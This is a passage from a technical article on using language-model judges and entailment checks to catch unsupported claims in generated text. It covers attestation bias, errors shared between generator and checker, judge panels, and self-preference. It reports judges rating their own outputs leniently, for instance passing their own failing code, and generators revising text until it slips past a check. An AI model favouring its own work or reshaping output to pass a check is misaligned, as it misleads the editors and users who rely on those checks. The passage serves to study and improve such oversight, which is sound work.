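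The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because the judge still found 87% of the errors when it saw everything except those sentences, although its false complaints nearly tripled. A judge can flag an unsupported claim without seeing the relevant passage, since the rest of the source doesn't support the claim either, but it needs the passage to recognise that a claim is supported.

A short extract is also not enough to check a claim about what a source leaves out. The improved contractor text states that the figures don't show what caused the rise. A judge can't confirm this from a three-sentence extract, because the rest of the source might give the cause.

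The same study also tested a check without a language-model judge. It used an entailment graph, in which a program links each claim to source sentences using scores from a DeBERTa entailment model, then looks for patterns such as a claim with no support. On 390 RAGTruth answers, the graph found 92.7% of the errors and the judge found 91.5%, and the graph raised about a quarter fewer false alarms. The entailment model alone, comparing pairs of sentences, had found only 64%.

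The graph failed on summaries. It flagged 96% of the HaluEval summaries that contained errors, but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. Summaries mostly paraphrase, and this entailment model tended to label paraphrases as unsupported. The graph may be a low-compute option for answers that stay close to the wording of their source, but builders should test it on the kind of text it will check.

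### A false source

If the company miscounted its complaints, a check that passes the false figure of 150 has worked correctly. Using a better judge model or showing the judge more of the same source would not reveal the miscount. Someone would have to compare the source with the original complaints.

False material also misleads generators. When Kumar and colleagues presented a plausible wrong answer as the source, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 33% of questions correctly, compared with 95% when given the right material. An entailment check that used the same false source would probably pass every answer that repeated the error.

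Some builders want the judge to use its own knowledge to catch errors in the evidence. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. Seven models were asked about claims several times without evidence, then shown falsified evidence. Where a model had consistently given the right verdict, it kept that verdict between 30% (Llama3-8B) and 72% (DeepSeek-v3) of the time. Sun and colleagues count keeping the verdict as success because they are testing whether models can tell what is true, but it would be an error in an entailment check.

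Suppose the company's source also stated that complaints averaged five a day over the 30 days of May. May has 31 days, so the claim "May had 30 days" is false but supported. A judge that also checks claims against the calendar might flag it, which would help an editor. But if a flag can mean either "the source doesn't support this" or "the source is wrong", the editor won't know which document to correct. It is clearer to ask the judge about support and truth separately.

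Judges sometimes reject supported claims even when told to follow the supplied text. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer to mark. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer and asked the judges to mark against that. In one case, they changed the reference answer to a question about the best goalkeeper to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A candidate answer that named him should then count as correct.

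With random replacements like this one, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27 to 49 percentage points, depending on the dataset, while GPT-5's fell by less than three. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference matched the answer the judge would have given on its own, which suggests that the judges' own knowledge caused the problem. A more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop on one dataset from 37 points to 23, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop on another from 49 to 66. These tests cover only question answering, and some of the replacements were absurd, so judges may do better with the more ordinary mistakes in real sources.

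### Claims the judge already accepts

A judge's knowledge can also make it pass a claim that it should flag. Suppose the generator adds this sentence to the contractor text:

> 1 May is a public holiday in many countries.

The sentence about the holiday is true and could be relevant to late deliveries, but the company's source doesn't mention it, so an entailment check should flag it. A judge that learned about the holiday in training may accept the sentence as supported, especially since the source also concerns early May. If the generator learned the same fact, neither model will detect the missing support.

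In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) describe attestation bias, in which a model is more likely to answer that a text entails a claim if its training data attest to the claim. To measure this bias, they first asked each model whether a claim was true without showing it a text. They then paired claims with texts that did not entail them. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, so they replaced that text with a statement that he had lived in Texas, which does not entail the claim.

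LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were about twice as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" if they had already called the claim true. McKenna and colleagues also changed the names in pairs where the text did entail the claim, which leaves the logic intact. For example, India exporting tons of rice became Helsinki exporting tons of Granny Smith apples. GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of these entailments with the original names but only 55% with other common names. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference.

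Those models are now old. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested somewhat newer ones by removing evidence. A model decides whether a document supports or refutes a claim and cites the sentences it used. A program deletes those sentences and asks again. If $a_0$ is the model's accuracy with the full document and $a_r$ its accuracy after $r$ deletions, the share it keeps is

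$$g_r = \frac{a_r}{a_0}$$

Without the evidence, the model should answer that there isn't enough information, so $g_r$ should fall to zero. The results below are for FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Accuracy with full document | Kept after one deletion | Kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
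| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also trained on documents without the evidence | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Some of the accuracy left after one deletion is legitimate, because a document may support a claim in several places. Gemini's fall to 2% suggests it was mostly finding other evidence. GPT-4o-mini still gave the expected verdict for many claims after four deletions, when little or no evidence should have remained.

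Ordinary fine-tuning produced the most accurate model and the one least affected by missing evidence. Memory may not be the only reason missing evidence affected it so little. Its training examples always included the evidence, so "not enough information" was never the right answer. Adding examples where it was the right answer almost eliminated the problem on FEVER. On climate claims, however, the model trained with those examples was 75% accurate, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning.

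Smaller entailment models can miss the same kind of error. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages. If the generator still gave the original fact, it had answered from memory. Depending on the generator, this happened in 1% to 16% of the cases they could classify. Every such answer contradicted its passages, but four entailment models were no better than chance at telling these answers from answers that followed the passages. In one test, the average entailment score was 0.33 for answers from memory and 0.21 for answers from the passages. Both scores are low, so the entailment model may have been poor at finding a date in a passage, whether or not it remembered the original date.

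More capable judges seem to accept fewer additions. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same answers, and Sonnet found many more claims that went beyond the supplied material. The study attributes most of the difference to Haiku being lenient in general, so it doesn't show how many of the missed claims Haiku accepted from memory.

### Quotes and altered facts

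One remedy is to make the judge copy the sentence that supports a claim before it gives a verdict. No such sentence exists for the claim about the public holiday. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which checks medical answers, each claim comes with a quote from a clinical guideline, and the judge is told to treat that quote as the only source of support. The judge also sees the user's question, but may use it only to understand the claim.

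Requiring the judge to quote its evidence makes the verdict easier for an editor to check, but the judge can still fill gaps in the source with information from its training. Deng and colleagues found that models sometimes cited an unrelated or nonexistent sentence when they no longer had the real evidence. A real quote can also mislead if the next sentence qualifies it, and some claims, such as George Harrison's age, need more than one sentence to support them.

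Kumar and colleagues required the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors the judge found fell by only half a percentage point. However, the judge did not have to justify the claims it passed, which is necessary to reduce attestation bias.

Altered facts can show whether a judge is using the source at all. The table applies Lee and colleagues' design to the Eiffel Tower.

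| Source puts the tower in | Claim puts the tower in | Correct verdict | Verdict from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | Pass | Pass |
| Paris | Rome | Flag | Flag |
| Rome | Rome | Pass | Flag |
| Rome | Paris | Flag | Pass |

When the source is accurate, a judge can get both verdicts right from memory, so only the altered source shows whether the judge is using the source. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the judges did worst when the reference and the answer contained the same false fact. This corresponds to the case where the source and the claim both put the tower in Rome.

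How the passages are altered can affect the results. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not the titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory. One generator also ignored the passages more often when the change was larger, 5% of the time when the false date was two to five years off and 16% when it was more than a century off. The largest generator they tested often detected the alteration, and about a quarter of its answers gave both dates and included an objection to the source. A judge that detects an alteration may also behave differently than it would with an ordinary document.

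Builders can also hide familiar names during the check by replacing them with labels such as "location X". *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) lists this among earlier remedies for memory bias. In McKenna and colleagues' tests, such labels reduced the effect of memory but made another shortcut more prominent. The models tended to answer "entailment" when the claim used more common words than the text. This shortcut often gives the right answer, since "sprint" entails the more common word "run", but a claim can use more common words without being supported by the text. According to *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025), fine-tuning on entailment data makes models rely more on word frequency.

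A simpler test leaves the source unchanged. The builder gives the judge the contractor source with the claim that 1 May is a public holiday in many countries, and then with the same claim about 12 May. Nothing in the source indicates whether either date is a holiday, so the judge should flag both claims. If it passes the true claim and flags the false one, it is using knowledge from its training. One pair could give this result by chance, so the builder needs many pairs on subjects the generator is likely to write about.

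## When one model checks another

Companies often have one language model check another's text because they expect the two models to make different mistakes. If the generator gets a claim wrong, a checker that would have made the same mistake passes it, and an editor who reads only flagged claims won't see it. In the public holiday example, this happened because both models had learned the same fact in training. Two models may also misread the same ambiguous sentence, or both accept a plausible but unsupported claim, such as that a new contractor led to more complaints.

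Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that people who rely on one model to check another almost never test whether the two fail on different claims. They can't learn this from how often the models agree, because two models also agree when they make the same mistake.

### The false agreement rate

False agreement occurs when two models accept the same false claim. Its rate depends on how often each model accepts false claims and how much their errors overlap.

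Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and let $FA$ be the share that both accept. For each false claim, write 1 if a model accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance of the two models' scores is $FA - p_1p_2$, and a score with mean $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so rearranging gives

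$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The term $p_1p_2$ is the overlap that would occur if the errors were independent. The rest is the extra overlap from correlated errors. False agreement cannot exceed the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$, since both models have to accept the claim.

Suppose the first model accepts 100 of 1,000 false claims (10%) and the second accepts 50 (5%).

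| Correlation of errors | False claims both accept (of 1,000) | False agreement | Share of the first model's errors that the second also accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.26 | 22 | 2.2% | 22% |
| 0.36 | 29 | 2.9% | 29% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 50 | 5% | 50% |

The correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from different families and from the same family, respectively. If the first model is the generator and the second is the checker, the last column shows how often the checker misses the generator's errors. A developer who tested the checker on a general set of false claims would expect it to miss 5% of them, but it would miss 22% to 29% of the claims that this generator gets wrong.

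A checker whose errors are less correlated with the generator's can still produce more false agreement if it is less accurate. If the developer switches to a checker with a correlation of 0.15 that accepts 10% of false claims, false agreement is 2.35%, slightly higher than the 2.2% for the more accurate checker with a correlation of 0.26.

The formula applies equally to unsupported claims. However, most research on shared errors concerns false claims or wrong answers, often with no source, so its figures are only a rough guide to entailment checks.

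### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard where 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

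Two models could often choose the same wrong option because it looks more plausible than the others, even if the models have nothing else in common. But if every model tends to accept an unsupported claim, a checker may accept it too, whatever the reason.

Models from the same company or with the same base architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size. Replacing a weak checker with a strong one therefore lowers the checker's error rate but may make its errors more correlated with those of a strong generator.

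Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges by treating their answers as the answer key. A judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marked right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. This test exaggerates the problem for entailment checks, because the judge in an entailment check can look at the source instead of relying on its own answer.

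A checker built in a different way may still make the same errors. Jev, the cheap model tested by do Rosario and Atef, is a "decision model", which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares how Jev, a similar model called Decider from Perplexity, and three general language models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria.

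The researchers compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors on rating scales with the three language models' answers. The models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the models gave the same wrong answer in 86.5% of cases, compared with an expected 48%.

Some of these may not be clear errors. Among items that several people had rated, most of Jev's confident errors were on ones the raters disagreed about. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the models' instructions left out, which would make every model depart from the human ratings in the same direction. That would still matter for an entailment check, because if the prompt doesn't say whether to accept a claim that drops the source's "perhaps", several judges may all accept it.

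Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated cascades, in which Jev or the Decider answers first and passes its less confident verdicts to a language model. This saved money, but with the cheaper language models it never improved accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that cascades of decision models alone improved accuracy on a task closer to an entailment check. Whether a second model helps seems to depend on the task as well as the models.

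### Finding shared errors without labels

Calculating false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without that information, using pairs of claims in which exactly one is true. In one pair, one claim is that 61 is smaller than 72 and the other is that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, even if no one has checked which claim is false.

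The share of pairs in which both models accept both the true and the false statement is a lower bound on false agreement, called the consistency floor. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them, so false agreement is 10%. If both also accept the true statement in six of those ten, the floor is 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent, so they look the same as correct answers.

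A developer could run a similar test on an entailment check by giving it "Complaints rose in May" and "Complaints did not rise in May". A consistent source can't support both, so a check that passes both has made at least one mistake. A check that passes only one could still be wrong, because the source may support neither.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. The models tended to answer "yes" too often, which made the floor look more effective than it is. After the researchers corrected for this, the floor revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models agreed on was false, but the floor could prove only 2% to 11%.

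One of the three was RTE, which consists of entailment pairs, so the models had a text to compare with each claim. Two models both accepted about 21% of its false claims, even after the correction for their tendency to answer "yes". Having the text did not prevent shared errors, although the models gave only yes-or-no answers without reasoning.

The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its answer. Across all the datasets, false agreement fell from 13.3% with the models' answers to 9.1% with one kind of probe. Almost all of the improvement came from better accuracy. The false agreement expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

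### Choosing a checker from another family

A common precaution is to use a checker from a different company or model family. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, this lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with the same kind of probe, but it lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). False agreement between individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered much more than whether they came from the same family.

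The benefit was small partly because these models often accepted around 20% of false claims, so they would have shared many errors even if their errors had been independent. For more accurate models, correlation matters relatively more. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, the same drop in correlation cuts false agreement by almost a quarter, from 2.9% to 2.2%.

These models also judged fixed claims from datasets, not each other's writing. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when models check each other's writing. A generator's false claims are the ones it rates as plausible rather than a random selection, and a similar checker may rate the same ones as plausible.

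Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) did have models check each other's answers, in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They tested models on nine sets of problems, including maths, logic and general knowledge, and measured how much a checker helped:

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are correct} - \text{share of all answers that are correct}$$

Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a checker in the same family, and most from a checker in another family. Models that solved the problems more accurately were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

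Newer reasoning models may also gain little from checking themselves because they already do so while writing. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but only 1–2% from older model families.

The evidence for using a checker from a different model family is therefore stronger when the checker reads what the generator wrote, although the models in Lu and colleagues' study solved problems without a source text. Switching families takes little effort and may help, but a developer still has to measure how often the two models make the same errors on the kind of text they will handle.

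### Panels of judges

If one checker can make the same mistakes as the generator, a developer might use several and take a vote. If their errors were independent, three checkers that each miss 20% of unsupported claims would all miss the same claim only 0.8% of the time.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled pairs of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

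To estimate how much the panel's votes were worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

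The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member alone on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A developer would need labelled data to know which judge is best. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't help much either, even with weights based on the correct answers.

Unanimous verdicts were more reliable than split ones, but 9.1% of them were still wrong. Kohli estimates that only about 0.02% would have been wrong if the judges' errors had been independent. Choosing one judge from each model family didn't make the panel more independent, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

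Many of these pairs were hard for people too. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs in the main dataset. Even on those, the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones, so ambiguity can't explain most of the problem. Some of the errors would also be harmless in an entailment check. Confusing neutral with contradiction, for example, makes no difference if the check flags both as unsupported.

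Sending a person only the claims that a panel of judges disagrees on also saves time, but it misses false claims that every judge accepts. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) gave three small models false claims made by changing a number in a true one. Without a source, all three accepted the same 16% of the changed claims that a stronger model could detect, about three times as many as if their errors had been independent. Checking further only when the judges disagreed caught none of these claims.

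### Self-preference

Some companies use the same model to generate text and to judge it. The judge then has the same gaps in knowledge as the generator, and it may also rate its own text too highly, a bias researchers call self-preference.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average.

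This could happen without the models recognising their own writing. A model that has wrongly learned that a drug is the best treatment will recommend it, and will also give a high rank to answers that recommend it. The other judges are an imperfect standard too, since they may share mistakes with one another.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used a firmer standard in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, where models judged criteria that a program can also test, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. On the coding tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. The ratio can be that large only if GPT-5 wrongly passed no more than 5% of the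 unrelated models' failures.

The effect was weaker on the simpler instructions, where it was statistically significant for only two of the twelve judges. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier studies often mistook uncertainty for self-preference. A model that answers a question wrongly is probably also bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. To separate the two effects, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35% probability of being the better answer, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. About half of the earlier results they re-examined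 remained statistically significant after this correction.

Pombal and colleagues say that their result holds after allowing for difficulty, and Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly older models, so the size of the effect in current judges is still uncertain. An unsupported claim passes whether the judge favours its own text or finds the question too hard, but the remedy differs. A different judge may help with favouritism even if it's no more accurate, but if the question is too hard, an equally capable model will probably get it wrong too.

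Authorship labels can also influence a judge's scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task in which models made selections instead of writing text, so writing style couldn't reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told who had made a selection. But judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, even when the labels were false. A prompt for an entailment check should therefore not tell the judge that it wrote the text.

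Judges seem to favor their own model's text less when they have a source. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests whether answers rest on a long document, found that judges rated their own model's answers 3.23% higher on average. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) found that when models used passages to answer questions, they showed little preference for passages they had written, and whether a passage was factual mattered more.

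It can be hard to tell self-preference from ordinary leniency. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, switching the judge from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised the measured rate of added claims from 0.25 to 0.56 in Haiku's answers, but only from 0.26 to 0.41 in a Llama model's answers. Haiku may have judged its own answers more leniently, or those answers may have contained additions that were harder to spot.

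### Who checks the checker

If a generator needs a checker because it makes mistakes, the checker seems to need one too, and so on without end. *Grading the Graders* (2026) calls this "trust recursion". Adding another model doesn't end it, because the new model may make the same mistakes as the models it checks. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that judge other judges, concludes that extra layers have limited value for this reason.

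*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examined which conditions in the EU AI Act a program could check. A panel of models couldn't find its own blind spots, so the researchers wrote a program for each condition and compared its results with another model's. They kept a condition only if the two agreed on every test case, but about a fifth of the 43 conditions they kept should have been excluded. The other model shared the panel's blind spots, so a program could agree with it on every case by making the same mistakes.

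According to *Grading the Graders*, a chain of checks has to end in something other than another model's judgment, such as a program, a definition or an agreed standard. A program can check whether going from 120 to 150 is a rise of 25%, and its errors are unlikely to match a language model's. Checking whether the source supports a causal link usually ends with people applying a written definition, such as the one by Rashkin and colleagues, because no simple program can settle the question.

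A checker can be useful without being perfect or having a perfect checker of its own. Comparing one claim with a supplied source is easier than writing a long answer from memory, so a model can catch many errors it would have made if it had written the answer itself.

Zhou and Lin's experiment supports this. Without a source, a majority of their three judges accepted 43% of the claims with changed numbers and only 58% of the true claims. When the same judges received trusted reference texts, they accepted every true claim and none of the changed ones. These comparisons were easy because each false claim differed from a true one by a single detail that the reference contradicted.

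They also tested the judges on 190 false scientific claims, with the abstract of a published study as the source. All three judges accepted ten of these claims without the abstract and none with it. Individual judges still made some errors with the abstract, and these remained slightly correlated. A panel of three larger models did worse without the abstract, unanimously accepting 21 claims.

The reference texts made the judges worse at catching one type of error, claims that contradict themselves. A majority of the judges accepted such claims about 1% of the time without a reference and 14% of the time with one. The judges may have focused on comparing the claim with the reference and missed the contradiction within the claim.

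The argument is also weaker when the generator has the source, as when it writes a summary. The checker still has the simpler task, but a misleading sentence in the source could mislead both models.

A check whose errors correlate with the generator's can still improve a text. In the earlier document with 100 claims, five of them unsupported, a check with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 reduced the unsupported share from 5% to 1.3% of the claims that passed. If errors shared by the two models lower the sensitivity to 0.5, about 2.5 unsupported claims and 76 supported ones pass, and the unsupported share is 3.2%. The check stops helping only when it flags unsupported claims no more often than supported ones, which here means a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

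### What human-labelled samples add

Developers can measure false agreement by having people read a random sample of the claims that passed. Editors usually read only the flagged claims, which shows them the check's false alarms but none of its misses. If people read 300 passed claims and find four unsupported, then an estimated 1.3% of all passed claims are unsupported, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 3.4%. This estimate requires no assumptions about how the models' errors are correlated.

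A labelled sample of all the claims, including flagged ones, can also be used with the methods described earlier to correct the error rate that a judge reports. The simplest method subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that this estimate is unbiased for samples of any size, although it can still be far off when the sample is small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software tool that requires at least 15 labelled items, because with very few labels the correction can be less accurate than using the human labels alone.

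People can find more errors by reading the riskiest claims first. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two probes had accepted and ranked them by how close either probe had come to rejecting them. In the tenth closest to rejection, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% in a random selection. A sample chosen this way can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, because it is selected to contain more errors. It would also miss the kind of confident error that Rao and Callison-Burch found most of their judges repeating.

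The labels depend on human judgement. Lee and colleagues use a calibration set in their correction for judges, and they assume that annotators either agree or settle disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. Such a rule gives annotators a standard that doesn't come from the models being tested, though they can still make mistakes.

Labelled samples also go out of date. Zhou and Lin used one to decide whether a panel's agreement could be trusted without a source. For self-contradictory claims, the sample correctly showed that it could, since the panel rarely accepted them. When claims with changed numbers replaced the self-contradictory ones, the same panel accepted up to 43% of the false claims, and the old sample did not reveal the problem. A developer who changes the generator, the judge or the type of text therefore needs to label new claims.

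## What happens when text is revised to pass

Many builders use entailment checks to shape text as well as to measure it. They have the generator write several drafts and keep one that passes, send flagged claims back for rewriting, or train the generator on the check's scores. Readers then see only text that has already passed, and a sensitivity or specificity measured on ordinary text may not hold for it.

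### Rewriting until the check accepts

Suppose a generator has to write 1,000 sentences. For 900 of them, the source contains a clear answer, and every draft is supported. The other 100 have to explain why something happened, and nine in ten drafts contain an invented cause. The first draft of the whole text therefore has 90 unsupported sentences, or 9%. Each time a sentence is drafted, the check has an 80% chance of flagging it if it is unsupported and an 80% chance of passing it if it is supported.

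If an editor takes over each flagged sentence, 746 sentences pass the check, and 18 of those are unsupported. More invented claims pass with each attempt if the generator rewrites the flagged sentences itself.

| Drafts allowed per sentence | Sentences that pass | Unsupported among them | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 746 | 18 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 952 | 41 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 995 | 66 | 6.6% |
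| No limit | 1,000 | 69 | 6.9% |

Nearly all the plain sentences pass the check within three drafts. The hard ones fail repeatedly, and each new draft is another chance for an invented cause to pass undetected.

To get these numbers, let $u$ be the share of drafts that are unsupported, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. One draft passes with probability $A = c(1-u) + (1-s)u$. With up to $N$ drafts, the chance of ending with an unsupported sentence that passed is

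$$\frac{(1-s)\,u}{A}\,\bigl(1 - (1-A)^N\bigr)$$

For the hard sentences, $A$ is 0.26 and the fraction is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. This calculation rearranges a formula that Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* for the chance of ending with a correct answer. More drafts bring the result closer to the limit that the fraction sets, but only a better check or generator can change it.

The same check flags nothing in the finished text, because every sentence has already passed it. The earlier correction for a reported error rate also fails, because a flag rate of zero gives an impossible error rate of (0 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1), or −33%.

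The example assumes that the check misses errors at random, but real checks don't. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight judges. If some errors almost always pass and others almost never do, rewriting tends to replace errors the check catches with errors it misses. In the contractor text, a check might flag "Therefore complaints rose by 25%". A rewrite that only deletes "therefore" would probably pass, although the order of the sentences still suggests a causal link.

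A majority vote of several judges can make this worse. It lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct if it multiplies the number of wrong answers accepted by a larger factor than the number of right answers accepted. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on the maths problems but not on a set of science questions.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on computer code. Models wrote programs until one passed a benchmark's tests, and the researchers then ran a larger set of hidden tests on that program. Programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for each faulty program that passed the first tests, the best number of attempts was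 often below ten, and it could be zero for a weak model and a high penalty.

### Revising on a judge's feedback

A model should improve a draft more when it is told what is wrong than when it just tries again, provided the feedback is correct. Kumar and colleagues tested this mainly on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as length or required keywords. Two open models wrote 1,080 responses, which met 84% of the constraints, and then each model revised its own responses once. The researchers used the program, not a second judge, to score the revisions, because a judge that shared the errors of the one giving feedback would have counted changes based on those errors as improvements.

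They ran the same test on questions with known answers (HaluEval) and on arithmetic problems (GSM8K).

| | IFEval, constraints met | HaluEval, answers correct | GSM8K, solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from a judge denied the relevant material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Feedback from a judge that saw the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
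| Correct report from the program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

For IFEval, the program listed the constraints that the response had failed. For the other two, it only identified which answers were wrong.

On IFEval, the judge without the material saw the response but not the instruction. When the generator acted on this judge's feedback, it fixed 90 constraints and broke 331, while it fixed 98 and broke 56 when told only to revise. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken constraints, and the generator broke the other 146 while editing something else. In a three-round test on 300 of the responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73% after the first round, 71% after the second and 68% after the third.

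Few deployed judges are given as little information as this one. In a follow-up, the judge was given the user's request with only the constraints removed, and the share still fell by eight percentage points. The HaluEval judge most resembles an entailment check without a source, since it had the question and lacked only the background text. Its feedback lowered accuracy by four points, but telling the generator to revise without feedback lowered it by three, so most of the loss may have come from revision itself.

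The fall to 70% is therefore not evidence against a judge that sees the source. When the same judge saw the material, its feedback raised the share of constraints met to 88%, though Kumar and colleagues don't claim that this beats a bare instruction to revise. On arithmetic, its feedback made the generator's results slightly worse. When they replaced the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and showed it the material, results improved on all three tasks, by 7, 16 and 6 points. A judge apparently needs the material for its feedback to help, but it must also identify the errors correctly. None of the three tasks measured support in summaries or reports, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

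False alarms would probably matter there too. In the earlier document with 100 claims, 19 of the 23 flagged claims were supported, and the generator would be asked to change those too if all 23 were sent back. If it corrected the four real errors but made five of the supported claims unsupported, the document would end with six unsupported claims instead of five, including the one the check missed.

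### Passing by saying less

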